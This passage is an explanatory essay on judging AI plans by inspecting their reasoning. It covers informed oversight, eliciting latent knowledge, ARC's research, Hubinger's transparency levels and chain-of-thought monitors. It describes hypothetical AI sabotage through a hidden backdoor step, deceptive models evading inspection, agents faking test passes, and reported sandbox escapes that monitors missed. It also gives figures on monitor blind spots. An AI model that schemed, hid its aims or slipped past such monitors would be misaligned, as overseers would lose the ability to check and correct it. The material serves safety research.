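# Inspecting an AI's cognition as a substitute for judging its plans

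## Why examine how an AI thinks instead of what it proposes?

Process inspection is the practice of judging an AI system's plan by examining the thinking that produced it, either the reasoning the system wrote down or the numbers inside it while it worked. The more familiar practice, output evaluation, examines the plan or product itself, as when a teacher marks an essay or an engineer load-tests a bridge. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, took up process inspection because they expect some AI work to become too advanced for the people who request it to tell a good plan from a harmful one.

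Suppose the operators of a national power grid ask an AI to make the grid's control software more reliable, and it proposes a rewrite in 4,000 steps. The operators can state the aim and read any single step, but they have to approve or reject the plan without being able to follow how the steps together are supposed to produce the result.

Suppose the operators approve the plan and it goes wrong. One possible cause is sabotage. The AI meant to do harm, or to gain control over the grid that the operators would never grant, and step 2,317 opens a remote connection that looks like a maintenance port. Another is an unsanctioned subgoal, an intermediate aim that the operators did not authorise. In this case the AI really is working on reliability, but it has calculated that human dispatchers cause some of the outages, and a step in the middle of the plan removes their power to override the automatic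 controls. A third is an honest error. The AI assumed that every substation has the same protective equipment, but a few dozen old ones lack it and shut down on the first very cold evening.

A remedy for one of these may do nothing for the others. A perfectly loyal AI can still be wrong about old substations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that using AI agents to do safety research could produce a convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, because much of the research consists of tasks that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge.

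### Why reading the plan is not enough

One engineer could read 4,000 steps in about four months, at ten minutes a step. But the steps also interact, and they form roughly eight million pairs. Spending one minute on each pair would take the engineer more than sixty years of full-time work, and that would still leave out combinations of three.

The operators also see only the plan that the AI chose, not the alternatives, which they may not know exist. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a powerful AI searches through options that people do not, so people cannot foresee all its options. If the operators do not know those options, they cannot tell whether step 900 is the only sensible choice or a strange one with a hundred safer alternatives.

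The plan's effects also depend on how the grid behaves, which varies with weather, ageing hardware, electricity prices and what millions of people do when they come home. The operators should test the new software on a simulated grid, but a simulation contains only what its builders knew to put into it. Yudkowsky compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part of the drawing and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical regularities that they had not discovered.

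Engineers usually deal with this kind of ignorance by trying things out. A staged introduction, one region at a time, would expose many honest errors, but it is a much weaker defence against a fault that stays dormant until the last region has switched over. Some trials also can't be repeated if they fail. Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and then watch whether it does. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that developers can start again if an AI's mistake ruins an ordinary training run, but may not get another chance if there is a critical flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe.

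### Yudkowsky and Christiano on checkable plans

Yudkowsky generalizes from these observations, arguing that nobody can check the most important AI outputs in advance. His argument concerns a "pivotal act", his term for one large task, done with an AI's help, that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He does not recommend this, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act would take.

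Yudkowsky's argument starts from the premise that people cannot carry out a pivotal act now, since otherwise they would not need the AI. An AI that can plan one must therefore know things people do not, at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the desired result. People who lack that knowledge cannot work out from their own understanding everything else the sequence will do. Yudkowsky concludes that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan before it runs, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain, and so too weak for the pivotal act. He adds that an AI that understands its own situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, so good behaviour under observation is weak evidence that it is safe.

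Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and points out that verifying a solution is far easier than generating one in almost every field of research and development. This challenges the weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument, the move from "people could not have found this plan" to "people cannot check it". For example, many people who could not have invented a vaccine can read the results of its trial.

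Christiano also denies that safety must come from a single decisive act. AI systems could reduce the danger piecemeal, by advancing alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) or by demonstrating convincingly that unsafe AI is dangerous. People would then have smaller outputs to check and more chances to learn. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it.

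Christiano says that he states his disagreements mostly without argument, and the appeal to experience in research is weaker than it first seems. Most of that experience comes from checking work by people who were trying to get it right, in fields where an experiment or a calculation could expose a mistake. Yudkowsky worries about an author who wants the flaw to get through, and he remarks that nobody could give a full guarantee even about a hostile human of equal intelligence. Carlsmith gives some reason to think the answer depends on the subject. Humanity has a good record of telling sound work from unsound where researchers can measure a number, run an experiment or check mathematics, but a much poorer one where they can only think about a question, as in philosophy or forecasting the far future.

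The grid rewrite is far less consequential than a pivotal act, and operators can test much of it. But Yudkowsky's argument depends on the plan being valuable because it draws on knowledge the operators lack, which is also true here.

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

People can accept one kind of superhuman work, formalized mathematical proof, without understanding how it succeeds. Formalizing a proof means translating it into a programming language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every inference.

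On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof, with a Lean version, that VP ≠ VNP. The problem concerns two formulas for turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with the rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both formulas add up products that take one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives some of those products a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts that make the determinant quick to compute. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication.

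In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table requires a computation of size at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$, for some positive constant *c* and all sufficiently large *n*. Any polynomial $n^k$ equals $2^{k\log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows every fixed multiple of $\log n$, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

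No mathematician had worked through that proof by 25 November, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026). Fortnow had already called it the year's most important result in computational complexity. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that such confidence is reasonable because the Lean versions certify the proofs to a much higher standard than journals ordinarily require. A month earlier, in *The Mathocalypse*, he had described a more extreme case, an OpenAI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that result for many years. She found the proof's central construction to be "some alien craziness", even though the proof came with a Lean certificate.

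A formal proof can be checked whatever its author's motives. Success is defined exactly enough that no judgement is needed to tell whether a proof has achieved it, and a mechanical checker applies fixed rules to every line. If a hostile AI writes a proof and it passes a sound check, the theorem is true.

People still have one job, which is to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that a faulty translation could lead Lean to verify a different theorem from the one the author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, adds that AI-written code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. But checking the statement is far less work than following the proof. For VP ≠ VNP, somebody must read the definitions of the permanent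 and of the permitted computations, but can leave the argument to the machine.

More of the grid rewrite could be checked by formal proof than one might have guessed a few years ago. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. The grid operators could reasonably demand proofs that, for example, the new software never writes outside its own memory or never sends contradictory commands to the same circuit breaker. But they cannot formally specify everything they want, which is a grid that serves the country better and in which nobody has acquired power they should not have. Even a proof that the lights stay on would depend on a mathematical model of the physical grid, and that model might leave out the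 old substations. The operators need some other kind of evidence for whatever the proofs don't cover.

### Judging the plan by its source

People could ask other AIs to help them evaluate a plan, by splitting it into smaller questions or by debating its merits in front of a human judge. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far these methods can go, and doubts that a large team of average online gig workers could assess new research in string theory, no matter how finely the task was divided or how many AI debates they heard.

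The other option is to look at where the plan came from. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. Someone evaluating a string theory textbook by its output tries to follow the physics, while someone evaluating it by its process asks who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if Bob were a superintelligence.

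Carlsmith's example of an employee's code comes closest to the grid. A manager's review may catch accidental bugs but miss ones the employee has deliberately hidden. If the manager has good evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything, that review may be enough. Evidence about the process can therefore lower the standard that evaluation of the output has to meet.

Carlsmith's category is broad, including reputations and studies of how an AI behaves on easier tasks. Process inspection is the narrower part he calls transparency, which means examining the AI's thinking itself. He argues that with strong enough tools, people could get good evidence that an AI was trying its hardest to produce what they wanted, even if they could not evaluate the result. They might even draw out what the AI knows about the plan's effects but has not mentioned, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

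Yudkowsky's argument gives people a strong reason to want these tools, but he had little faith in them. He wrote in 2022 that nobody had any idea what was going on inside the huge arrays of numbers that make up a modern AI. Christiano agreed that the problem looked hard but thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic and poorly informed about the state of the research.

### What there is to inspect

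Those arrays of numbers belong to a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Most of today's leading AI systems are built on language models, which are neural networks that take text as input. A language model converts the text into numbers, each layer transforms them and passes the results on, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next fragment of text. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and the network computes them anew for each input.

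Each layer transforms its numbers using a separate set of values, called weights, which may number many billions. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It gives the network an enormous quantity of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. So nobody can look up an AI's intentions as an engineer might look up a rule in the grid's old control software, where somebody had a reason for writing the line of code that trips the breaker.

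Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the result, every method that produces the same result gets the same score.

Developers rely heavily on this method to produce reasoning models, which write text for themselves, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they act or answer. The CoT can serve as working memory, because everything the model has written so far becomes part of the input for what it writes next. Before proposing the grid rewrite, a reasoning model might write thousands of pages, noting for example that restarting the northern substations first would overload the coastal line, so the reverse order is worth trying.

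This leaves three routes for inspection. Overseers can read the chain of thought, usually with the help of a second AI, called a monitor, that flags whatever looks wrong. They can read the activations, using tools that detect patterns in the numbers corresponding to, for instance, deception. Or developers can build an agent whose goals and reasoning steps are readable from the start, a design similar to the compositional systems that *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) contrasts with conventional deep learning.

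## What would an inspection have to show to replace understanding the plan?

Suppose the grid operators inspect the AI's thinking and find nothing wrong. To approve the rewrite on that basis, without following its 4,000 steps, they have to rely on an argument like this one:

1. The operators, or the tools they use, have seen all the reasoning that shaped the plan.
2. If that reasoning had contained a bad aim, they would have recognised it.
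3. A planner that has no bad aims and enough skill produces acceptable plans.

If all of this is true, and the AI does have enough skill, then the plan is acceptable and nobody had to understand it.

Sabotage mainly threatens the first premise. An AI that hid a remote connection in step 2,317 has a reason to keep its purpose out of anything the operators might read. An unsanctioned subgoal is more likely to threaten the second, because the AI may have nothing to hide. It might reason openly that dispatchers cause outages and that the plan should limit their interventions. Someone skimming thousands of pages could mistake that for ordinary engineering, and could object only if they knew what the operators had authorised.

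Only the third premise deals with honest error, and a search for bad aims can't support it, however thorough the search is. The AI that assumed every substation has the same equipment was trying to help. Evidence of its skill has to come from elsewhere, such as its record on other grids, and even a skilled planner with no bad intent can produce a dangerous plan.

The first two premises are also hard to establish because they require showing that something is absent. The operators can reject the plan if they find one bad aim, but to approve it they must conclude that there are none.

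### When the planner knows something its overseer doesn't

In 2016 Christiano described a similar difficulty in training AI systems, which he called the problem of informed oversight. An overseer scores an AI's work, and the AI learns from the scores by reinforcement learning. Christiano assumes that the overseer is smarter than the AI, but the scores can still be wrong. Suppose the task is to draw an original picture, and the AI slightly alters an existing one. The AI only had to look at one picture, but to detect the copying from the result, the overseer would have to compare it with every picture in existence. The overseer's greater intelligence doesn't help much, because it doesn't know which picture the AI used.

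Watching the AI work could immediately reveal whether it copied a picture. Many neural networks use a mechanism called attention to select what material to use, and a record of those selections might identify the original. But if the AI memorised the original during training, it wouldn't have looked it up, and the overseer would have to find the picture somewhere in the network's weights. Christiano also considered training the AI to explain its choices. That gives the AI two conflicting objectives, because a helpful explanation will sometimes lower the score of the work it explains.

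Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Informed oversight* gives two more examples. In one, an AI fills in part of a Sudoku, and the overseer wants to reward only entries that belong to a complete solution. In the other, an AI draws a cat, and the overseer wants to be sure that the picture contains no secret message. A comment on the article notes that the AI can justify its Sudoku entries by showing the full solution, but there is no short proof that a picture hides nothing, only a short proof that it hides something. The grid rewrite is more like the cat, because an AI could prove its guilt by pointing to step 2,317 but has no comparable way to prove its innocence.

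Arbital notes that the overseer could solve the problem by seeing the AI's thoughts, but only if the overseer understands something about how that AI's mind is built.

Christiano later developed this idea into a general requirement called universality, which says roughly that an overseer should know everything relevant that the AI knows. Such an overseer would know that the picture was a copy, because the AI knows it. Its scores would also be safer to train on. If the AI always chooses the action with the higher score, then it chooses plan A over plan B only when the overseer expects A to turn out better. Anyone who trusts the overseer's knowledge over the AI's has no reason to suspect that the AI knows something the overseer doesn't that would reverse the ranking.

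In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tries to make this precise. He could not find a good definition of knowledge, so he works with beliefs instead, in the form of expectations about quantities. Let *X* be the number of hours of blackout in the first winter after the rewrite. The overseer expects a certain number, $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$, and the planner expects another, $\mathbb{E}^2[X]$. A third party, say the grid's chief engineer, has expectations too, written $\mathbb{E}$. From the engineer's point of view, the overseer's beliefs dominate the planner's if

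$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}[\,\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)]$$

for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever the engineer learns about what the overseer and the planner believe, the engineer's best guess is the overseer's. Suppose the engineer hears that the overseer expects 2 hours of blackout and the planner expects 40. An engineer who then raises the estimate to 30 thinks the planner knows something that the overseer has missed.

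A method of oversight is universal if it can supply a dominant overseer for any computation. Christiano is mainly interested in methods where the overseer needs only slightly more computing power than the system it oversees.

The definition also needs a way to find out what the planner believes, and asking the planner doesn't work if it might lie. Christiano therefore considers every reasonable way of inferring beliefs from a computation. For example, one could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its move what it must believe about the position. The overseer has to do better than the beliefs inferred by each of these methods. Christiano says deciding which methods count as reasonable is the most informal part of the definition.

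This is a very demanding standard, and he did not think any of the practical methods he listed would meet it without further ideas. It may also be stricter than the grid operators need. They want to know whether the AI is planning sabotage, and they could perhaps learn that without learning everything it knows about electricity. But even a universal overseer might not protect them from the old substations, because it can't learn about the missing equipment from the AI if the AI doesn't know about it.

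Knowledge can also take a form that people would not recognise. Christiano imagines a computation that simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. In a sense it contains a lot of information about them, but all its variables describe atoms. The overseer would have to discover which patterns of atoms are people before it could answer any question about them.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

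In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this translation problem through a thought experiment. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded.

An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can see the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery. The AI contains a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video would look good to a person. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, but the owner can still check whether the diamond is there at the end of the predicted video.

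A video can look good even when the diamond is gone. One sequence of actions might keep the robbers out, while another might let them take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this. The owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system, and a sufficiently capable AI might find a way around them all.

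The predictor seems to have the missing information, though. To predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the robbers have taken the real one, it must somehow account for the tampering. This is the latent knowledge in the paper's title. If the owner could ask whether the diamond was still in the room and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without finding out how the trick worked.

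The grid operators would benefit in the same way from asking whether dispatchers could still override the automatic controls after the rewrite. This question is about the plan's consequences, so the operators would not have to decide whether the AI's motives were good. An honest answer could expose sabotage, an unsanctioned subgoal, or a harmful side effect that the AI foresaw but didn't mention.

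To get such answers, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. People can train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the right answers. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They would then hope that the reporter also answers honestly in cases too complicated for them to judge.

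But at least two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's calculations that represent the diamond and translates them into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and reports that. In the easy cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers. When the diamond is gone and a good enough picture is covering the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

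Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets, networks of variables with arrows showing how they depend on each other, to describe the difference. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The direct translator needs a rule that converts the predictor's variables into the person's. The rule could be to search the points for the diamond, then check which of the person's categories that point belongs to. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and feeds them into a copy of the person's network.

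Ordinary training data cannot separate the honest reporter from the human simulator, because training corrects a reporter only when it answers an example wrongly, and both answer the examples correctly. The data may even favour the human simulator. People supplied all the answers, so if they mislabelled an example, the human simulator would reproduce their mistake and score better than the honest reporter.

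A person could create harder examples by secretly tampering with the camera and then supplying the true answer. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still fail if the AI's trick relied on physical principles that no human understands.

Another approach is to keep the same data but make training favour the direct translator in some other way, such as by penalising complexity. The direct translator sounds much simpler than the human simulator, because it only has to map certain human concepts to the predictor's variables, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people interpret what they see.

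The counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the model of a person stays the same size, but the translation can keep getting longer. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, a translator can find people or diamonds easily. The translation is longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or the fields of fundamental physics. Eventually imitating a person would be simpler than translating, and the penalty would favour the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't very realistic, but they expect that other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect. They were more hopeful about penalising computing time, since a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they did not find a version they could be sure of.

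The two reporters show why a good score on questions with known answers is weak evidence about the rest. An inspection tool might correctly identify every act of sabotage that human experts had labelled because it had learned what experts notice, but the operators need it to find sabotage that experts would miss. This doesn't show that a real reporter would turn into a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that will keep working however capable AI becomes.

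### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or would at least understand much better why it was so difficult. ARC has since turned to the more basic question of whether people can explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in untested situations.

*ARC's research agenda* (2026), a critique of the programme, says the programme targets catastrophic failures too rare to appear in testing. Suppose the new grid software fails disastrously on one input in ten million. A million random tests would miss the fault about 90% of the time. Yet if the software handles ten inputs a second, it will encounter such an input after about twelve days on average.

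The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate such probabilities from the network's internal structure instead of running it and counting failures. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, described early work on this in *Low probability estimation* (2025), where methods that used a network's internals beat simple random sampling. The team then moved to theory and to simpler cases, such as small networks with random weights. It conjectures that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. One ARC researcher wrote that the center's conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since first joining as an intern in 2022.

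Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in June 2026, describes how ARC hopes to use these methods. Researchers would watch a model's training to detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to improve their estimates of the model's behaviour. They would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure over a specified range of inputs, and train the model to reduce that probability. If this worked, they could train against catastrophic failures without waiting for one to happen.

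In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says that ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually, and he sees neural networks as more complex than the other things they study but not different in kind. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If so, a training process that can produce a capable network could also produce an explanation of it. He gives the second bet less than even odds.

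He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He considers the work worth pursuing because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Success would bear directly on the reporter, since an explanation might reveal, in one of his examples, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained.

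Such an inspection is still a long way off. Christiano notes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem by running it, but nobody can predict the figure by analysing how the model works. A discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the worry that a search for explanations could miss a secret plan to misbehave later. The search has limited capacity and will naturally spend it on whatever accounts for the model's performance, to which such a plan may contribute nothing. A commenter who had recently rejoined ARC replied that its answers to most of the questions raised were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, though perhaps no more comforting.

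### Hubinger's eight levels

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, offers a way to compare all these ambitions in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), where he distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency lets researchers choose some part of a model and find out what it does, while worst-case transparency lets them answer questions about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain aim anywhere.

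He also separates deceptive models from others. By a deceptive model he means one that understands something about its training and behaves well in order to get through it. Most of his levels are harder than the ones before:

1. Researchers can understand individual parts of a trained model.
2. They can also understand how and why those parts developed during training.
3. They can train a model until a part of it looks right to their tools, and trust that it really is right.
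4. They can determine whether something exists anywhere in a model, as long as the model is not deceptive.
5. They can also explain how such a thing developed, again only in models that are not deceptive.
6. They can train it away and trust that it has gone, with the same restriction.
7. They can do what levels 4 and 5 require even when a deceptive model is trying to evade their tools.
8. They can train away the deception itself and trust that it has gone.

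The grid operators need to know that no part of the AI's thinking aimed at sabotage, so level 1 is not enough. A tool at that level might explain exactly how the AI chose the voltage settings in step 900 but reveal nothing about step 2,317. Level 4 would be far more useful. Hubinger thinks it might solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because it would let researchers reliably determine whether a model knows a given fact.

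But a level 4 tool works only for models that are not deceptive, and it cannot establish whether a model is deceptive, so the operators would not know whether they could rely on it. They would need level 7 to be sure, and Hubinger considers that extremely difficult. Level 6 tools only have to withstand the training process, which makes small, local changes that researchers may be able to follow, while level 7 tools have to withstand a model that might be as intelligent as the people inspecting it.

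He suggests getting around this by using level 6 to remove something deception depends on, such as the ability to plan far ahead, before any deception appears. This works only if deception does depend on that ability, and Hubinger warns that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with future versions of itself. Removing long-range planning could also make the AI much less useful for the grid, where the operators wanted an AI that could plan 4,000 steps.

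### The odds after a clean reading

Hubinger's higher levels require reliable answers about the whole model, but an inspection can be useful without providing them. Suppose that, before any inspection, a plan like the grid rewrite has a 10% chance of containing hidden sabotage (counting unsanctioned subgoals as sabotage, for simplicity), a 5% chance of containing a serious honest error and an 85% chance of being sound. A monitor reads the AI's reasoning and flags 90% of sabotaged plans and 1% of all others. The 90% is the monitor's recall, the share of real misbehaviour it flags.

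Out of 10,000 such plans, 1,000 contain sabotage, and the monitor misses 100 of them. It also passes 495 of the 500 plans with a grave error, and 8,415 of the 8,500 sound ones. That makes 9,010 clean readings in total. The chance that a plan with a clean reading contains sabotage is therefore 100 in 9,010, or 1.1%. The same calculation gives these results for monitors with different recall:

| | Sabotage | Grave honest error | Sound |
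|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before inspection | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| After a clean reading, 50% recall | 5.3% | 5.3% | 89.4% |
| After a clean reading, 90% recall | 1.1% | 5.5% | 93.4% |
| After a clean reading, 100% recall | 0% | 5.6% | 94.4% |

With 90% recall, a clean reading makes sabotage about nine times less likely, and honest error becomes the main risk. The chance of an honest error rises slightly, because the monitor removes many sabotaged plans but hardly any mistaken ones. Even with a perfect monitor, more than one in twenty of the remaining plans would contain a grave error. After a clean reading from a good monitor, the operators would do better to spend their time on simulations and surveys of old equipment than on another search for hidden motives.

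With 50% recall, sabotage remains about as likely as error. The operators would then need to guard against both, and simulations may not reveal sabotage by an AI that knows what they test. It therefore matters a lot whether recall is really 90% or 50%, and test cases may not show which if real sabotage is better hidden than the sabotage in the tests.

A second monitor could help if it makes different mistakes. If it also has 90% recall and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, two clean readings would reduce the chance of sabotage to about 0.1%. But if both monitors learned from the same human judgements, they may overlook the same things. In the worst case, the second would miss every sabotaged plan that the first missed, and the chance of sabotage would still be 1.1%.

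## What can be caught by reading the AI's written reasoning?

A reasoning model that plans the grid rewrite produces written reasoning as well as the plan. If the AI included step 2,317 to give itself a backdoor, it may have written so somewhere in those thousands of pages of reasoning. The operators can't read them all, so they need a monitor to do it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several research institutes, recommends this kind of monitoring but calls it imperfect and possibly fragile.

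### From transcript to alarm

The monitor is usually a language model too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes using one advanced AI agent to check another as typical. An agent is a model that acts by using tools, such as a command line. Its transcript is a long series of steps. In each step, the agent writes some reasoning, issues a command and gets a result.

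Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, used a monitor that reads a whole transcript and gives it a suspicion score from 0 (honest work) to 1 (obvious cheating). They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the monitor's scores on 984 transcripts of honest work, which in principle would flag 5% of honest transcripts. Their main monitor actually flagged 8.4%, because it gives only a limited set of scores and many transcripts tie.

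Even a 5% false positive rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a grid company runs 10,000 agent tasks a week and ten of them involve sabotage. A monitor with 95% recall that also flags 5% of honest transcripts will catch nine or ten of the sabotage cases and raise about 500 false alarms. Reviewers would then have to read more than fifty flagged transcripts for each real case. A higher threshold for flagging would reduce their work but let more sabotage through.

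False alarms matter less for a single large plan. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if asking the model for another attempt takes few resources. Operators should limit these attempts, though, because asking until a plan passes also selects for plans whose faults the monitor can't detect.

When something is flagged, the system can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the transcript to a person. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Its most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

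### Reasoning, actions or both

A monitor that reads only the agent's actions still checks what does the damage, and it doesn't have to trust the AI's own account of those actions. But if step 2,317 of a plan opens a connection that looks like a maintenance port, the connection's purpose may appear only in the AI's written reasoning.

In 2025 OpenAI tested a monitor on an agent in training on programming tasks, and found it far more effective when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. One of the agent's tricks was to quit the tests early in a way that looked like a pass. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that read only actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. OpenAI expected the gap to widen as agents' work becomes more complex. Someone who reads 10,000 lines of new code may never find a bug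 that the agent planted there, but can more easily notice a problem if the agent keeps writing "Let's hack" in its reasoning.

Monitors that read only actions have also done worse against newer models. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a UK AISI test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts their access. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped the weakest sandbox unflagged in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, and Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs. The monitor still caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

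How much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning depends heavily on the case. Shiromani and Richter studied 1,095 transcripts in which an agent cheated on a command-line task by making an automatic check pass without doing the work. In about 77% of them, the cheating was visible in the actions. In the other 23%, the commands looked legitimate, and a monitor that read only the actions missed cheating that a monitor with access to the reasoning caught. An average over all the cases mostly reflects the easy ones, which may be why some researchers have found that hiding the reasoning from a monitor makes little difference, or even helps. The 23% matter to the grid operators because step 2,317 would probably be one of those cases.

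A monitor that read only the reasoning could show the operators what the AI wrote about step 2,317, but not whether the step matched that description.

### Measuring monitorability

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from actions, outputs and other available evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers led by Melody Guan tried to measure it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments.

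They used three types of evaluation. In *intervention* evaluations, they changed something in the task, such as adding a hint, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. The monitor had to work out from the transcript that the hint made the difference. *Process* evaluations used problems with only a few known routes to a solution, and the monitor had to identify the route the model took. In *outcome-property* evaluations, the monitor had to judge whether the result had some property, such as having been obtained by cheating. The operators' question about sabotage is of this last type.

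Simple accuracy would be a bad score here. If 10% of plans contain sabotage, a monitor that never flags anything is right 90% of the time. Guan and colleagues therefore multiply the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of good cases that it leaves alone:

$$\text{score} = \text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

A monitor's score is the share of sabotaged plans it flags multiplied by the share of other plans it leaves unflagged, so a monitor that flags nothing or everything scores 0. One that flags 90% of sabotaged plans and 1% of all others scores 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.89. If it caught only 50% of sabotaged plans, with the same false-alarm rate, it would score about 0.50. The formula weights missed sabotage and false alarms equally, but operators would not. A monitor with 60% recall and 1% false alarms gets the same score as one with 99% recall and 40% false alarms,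 even though the first misses two in five sabotaged plans and the second mainly wastes reviewers' time.

Most of the advanced models that Guan and colleagues tested were fairly monitorable, though not perfectly. Monitors did better when they could read the model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and outputs. They also did better when the model reasoned for longer, presumably because it then did more of the work in text. Developers can therefore match a larger model that reasons briefly by using a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power overall. Guan and colleagues also improved detection by asking the model follow-up questions about what it had done and giving the monitor the model's reasoning behind its replies.

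The operators face an AI that does the requested work properly and also does something else, and none of these tests quite matches that situation. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, comes closer. It presents a prototype that measures how well monitors catch agents doing side tasks.

### What monitors have found

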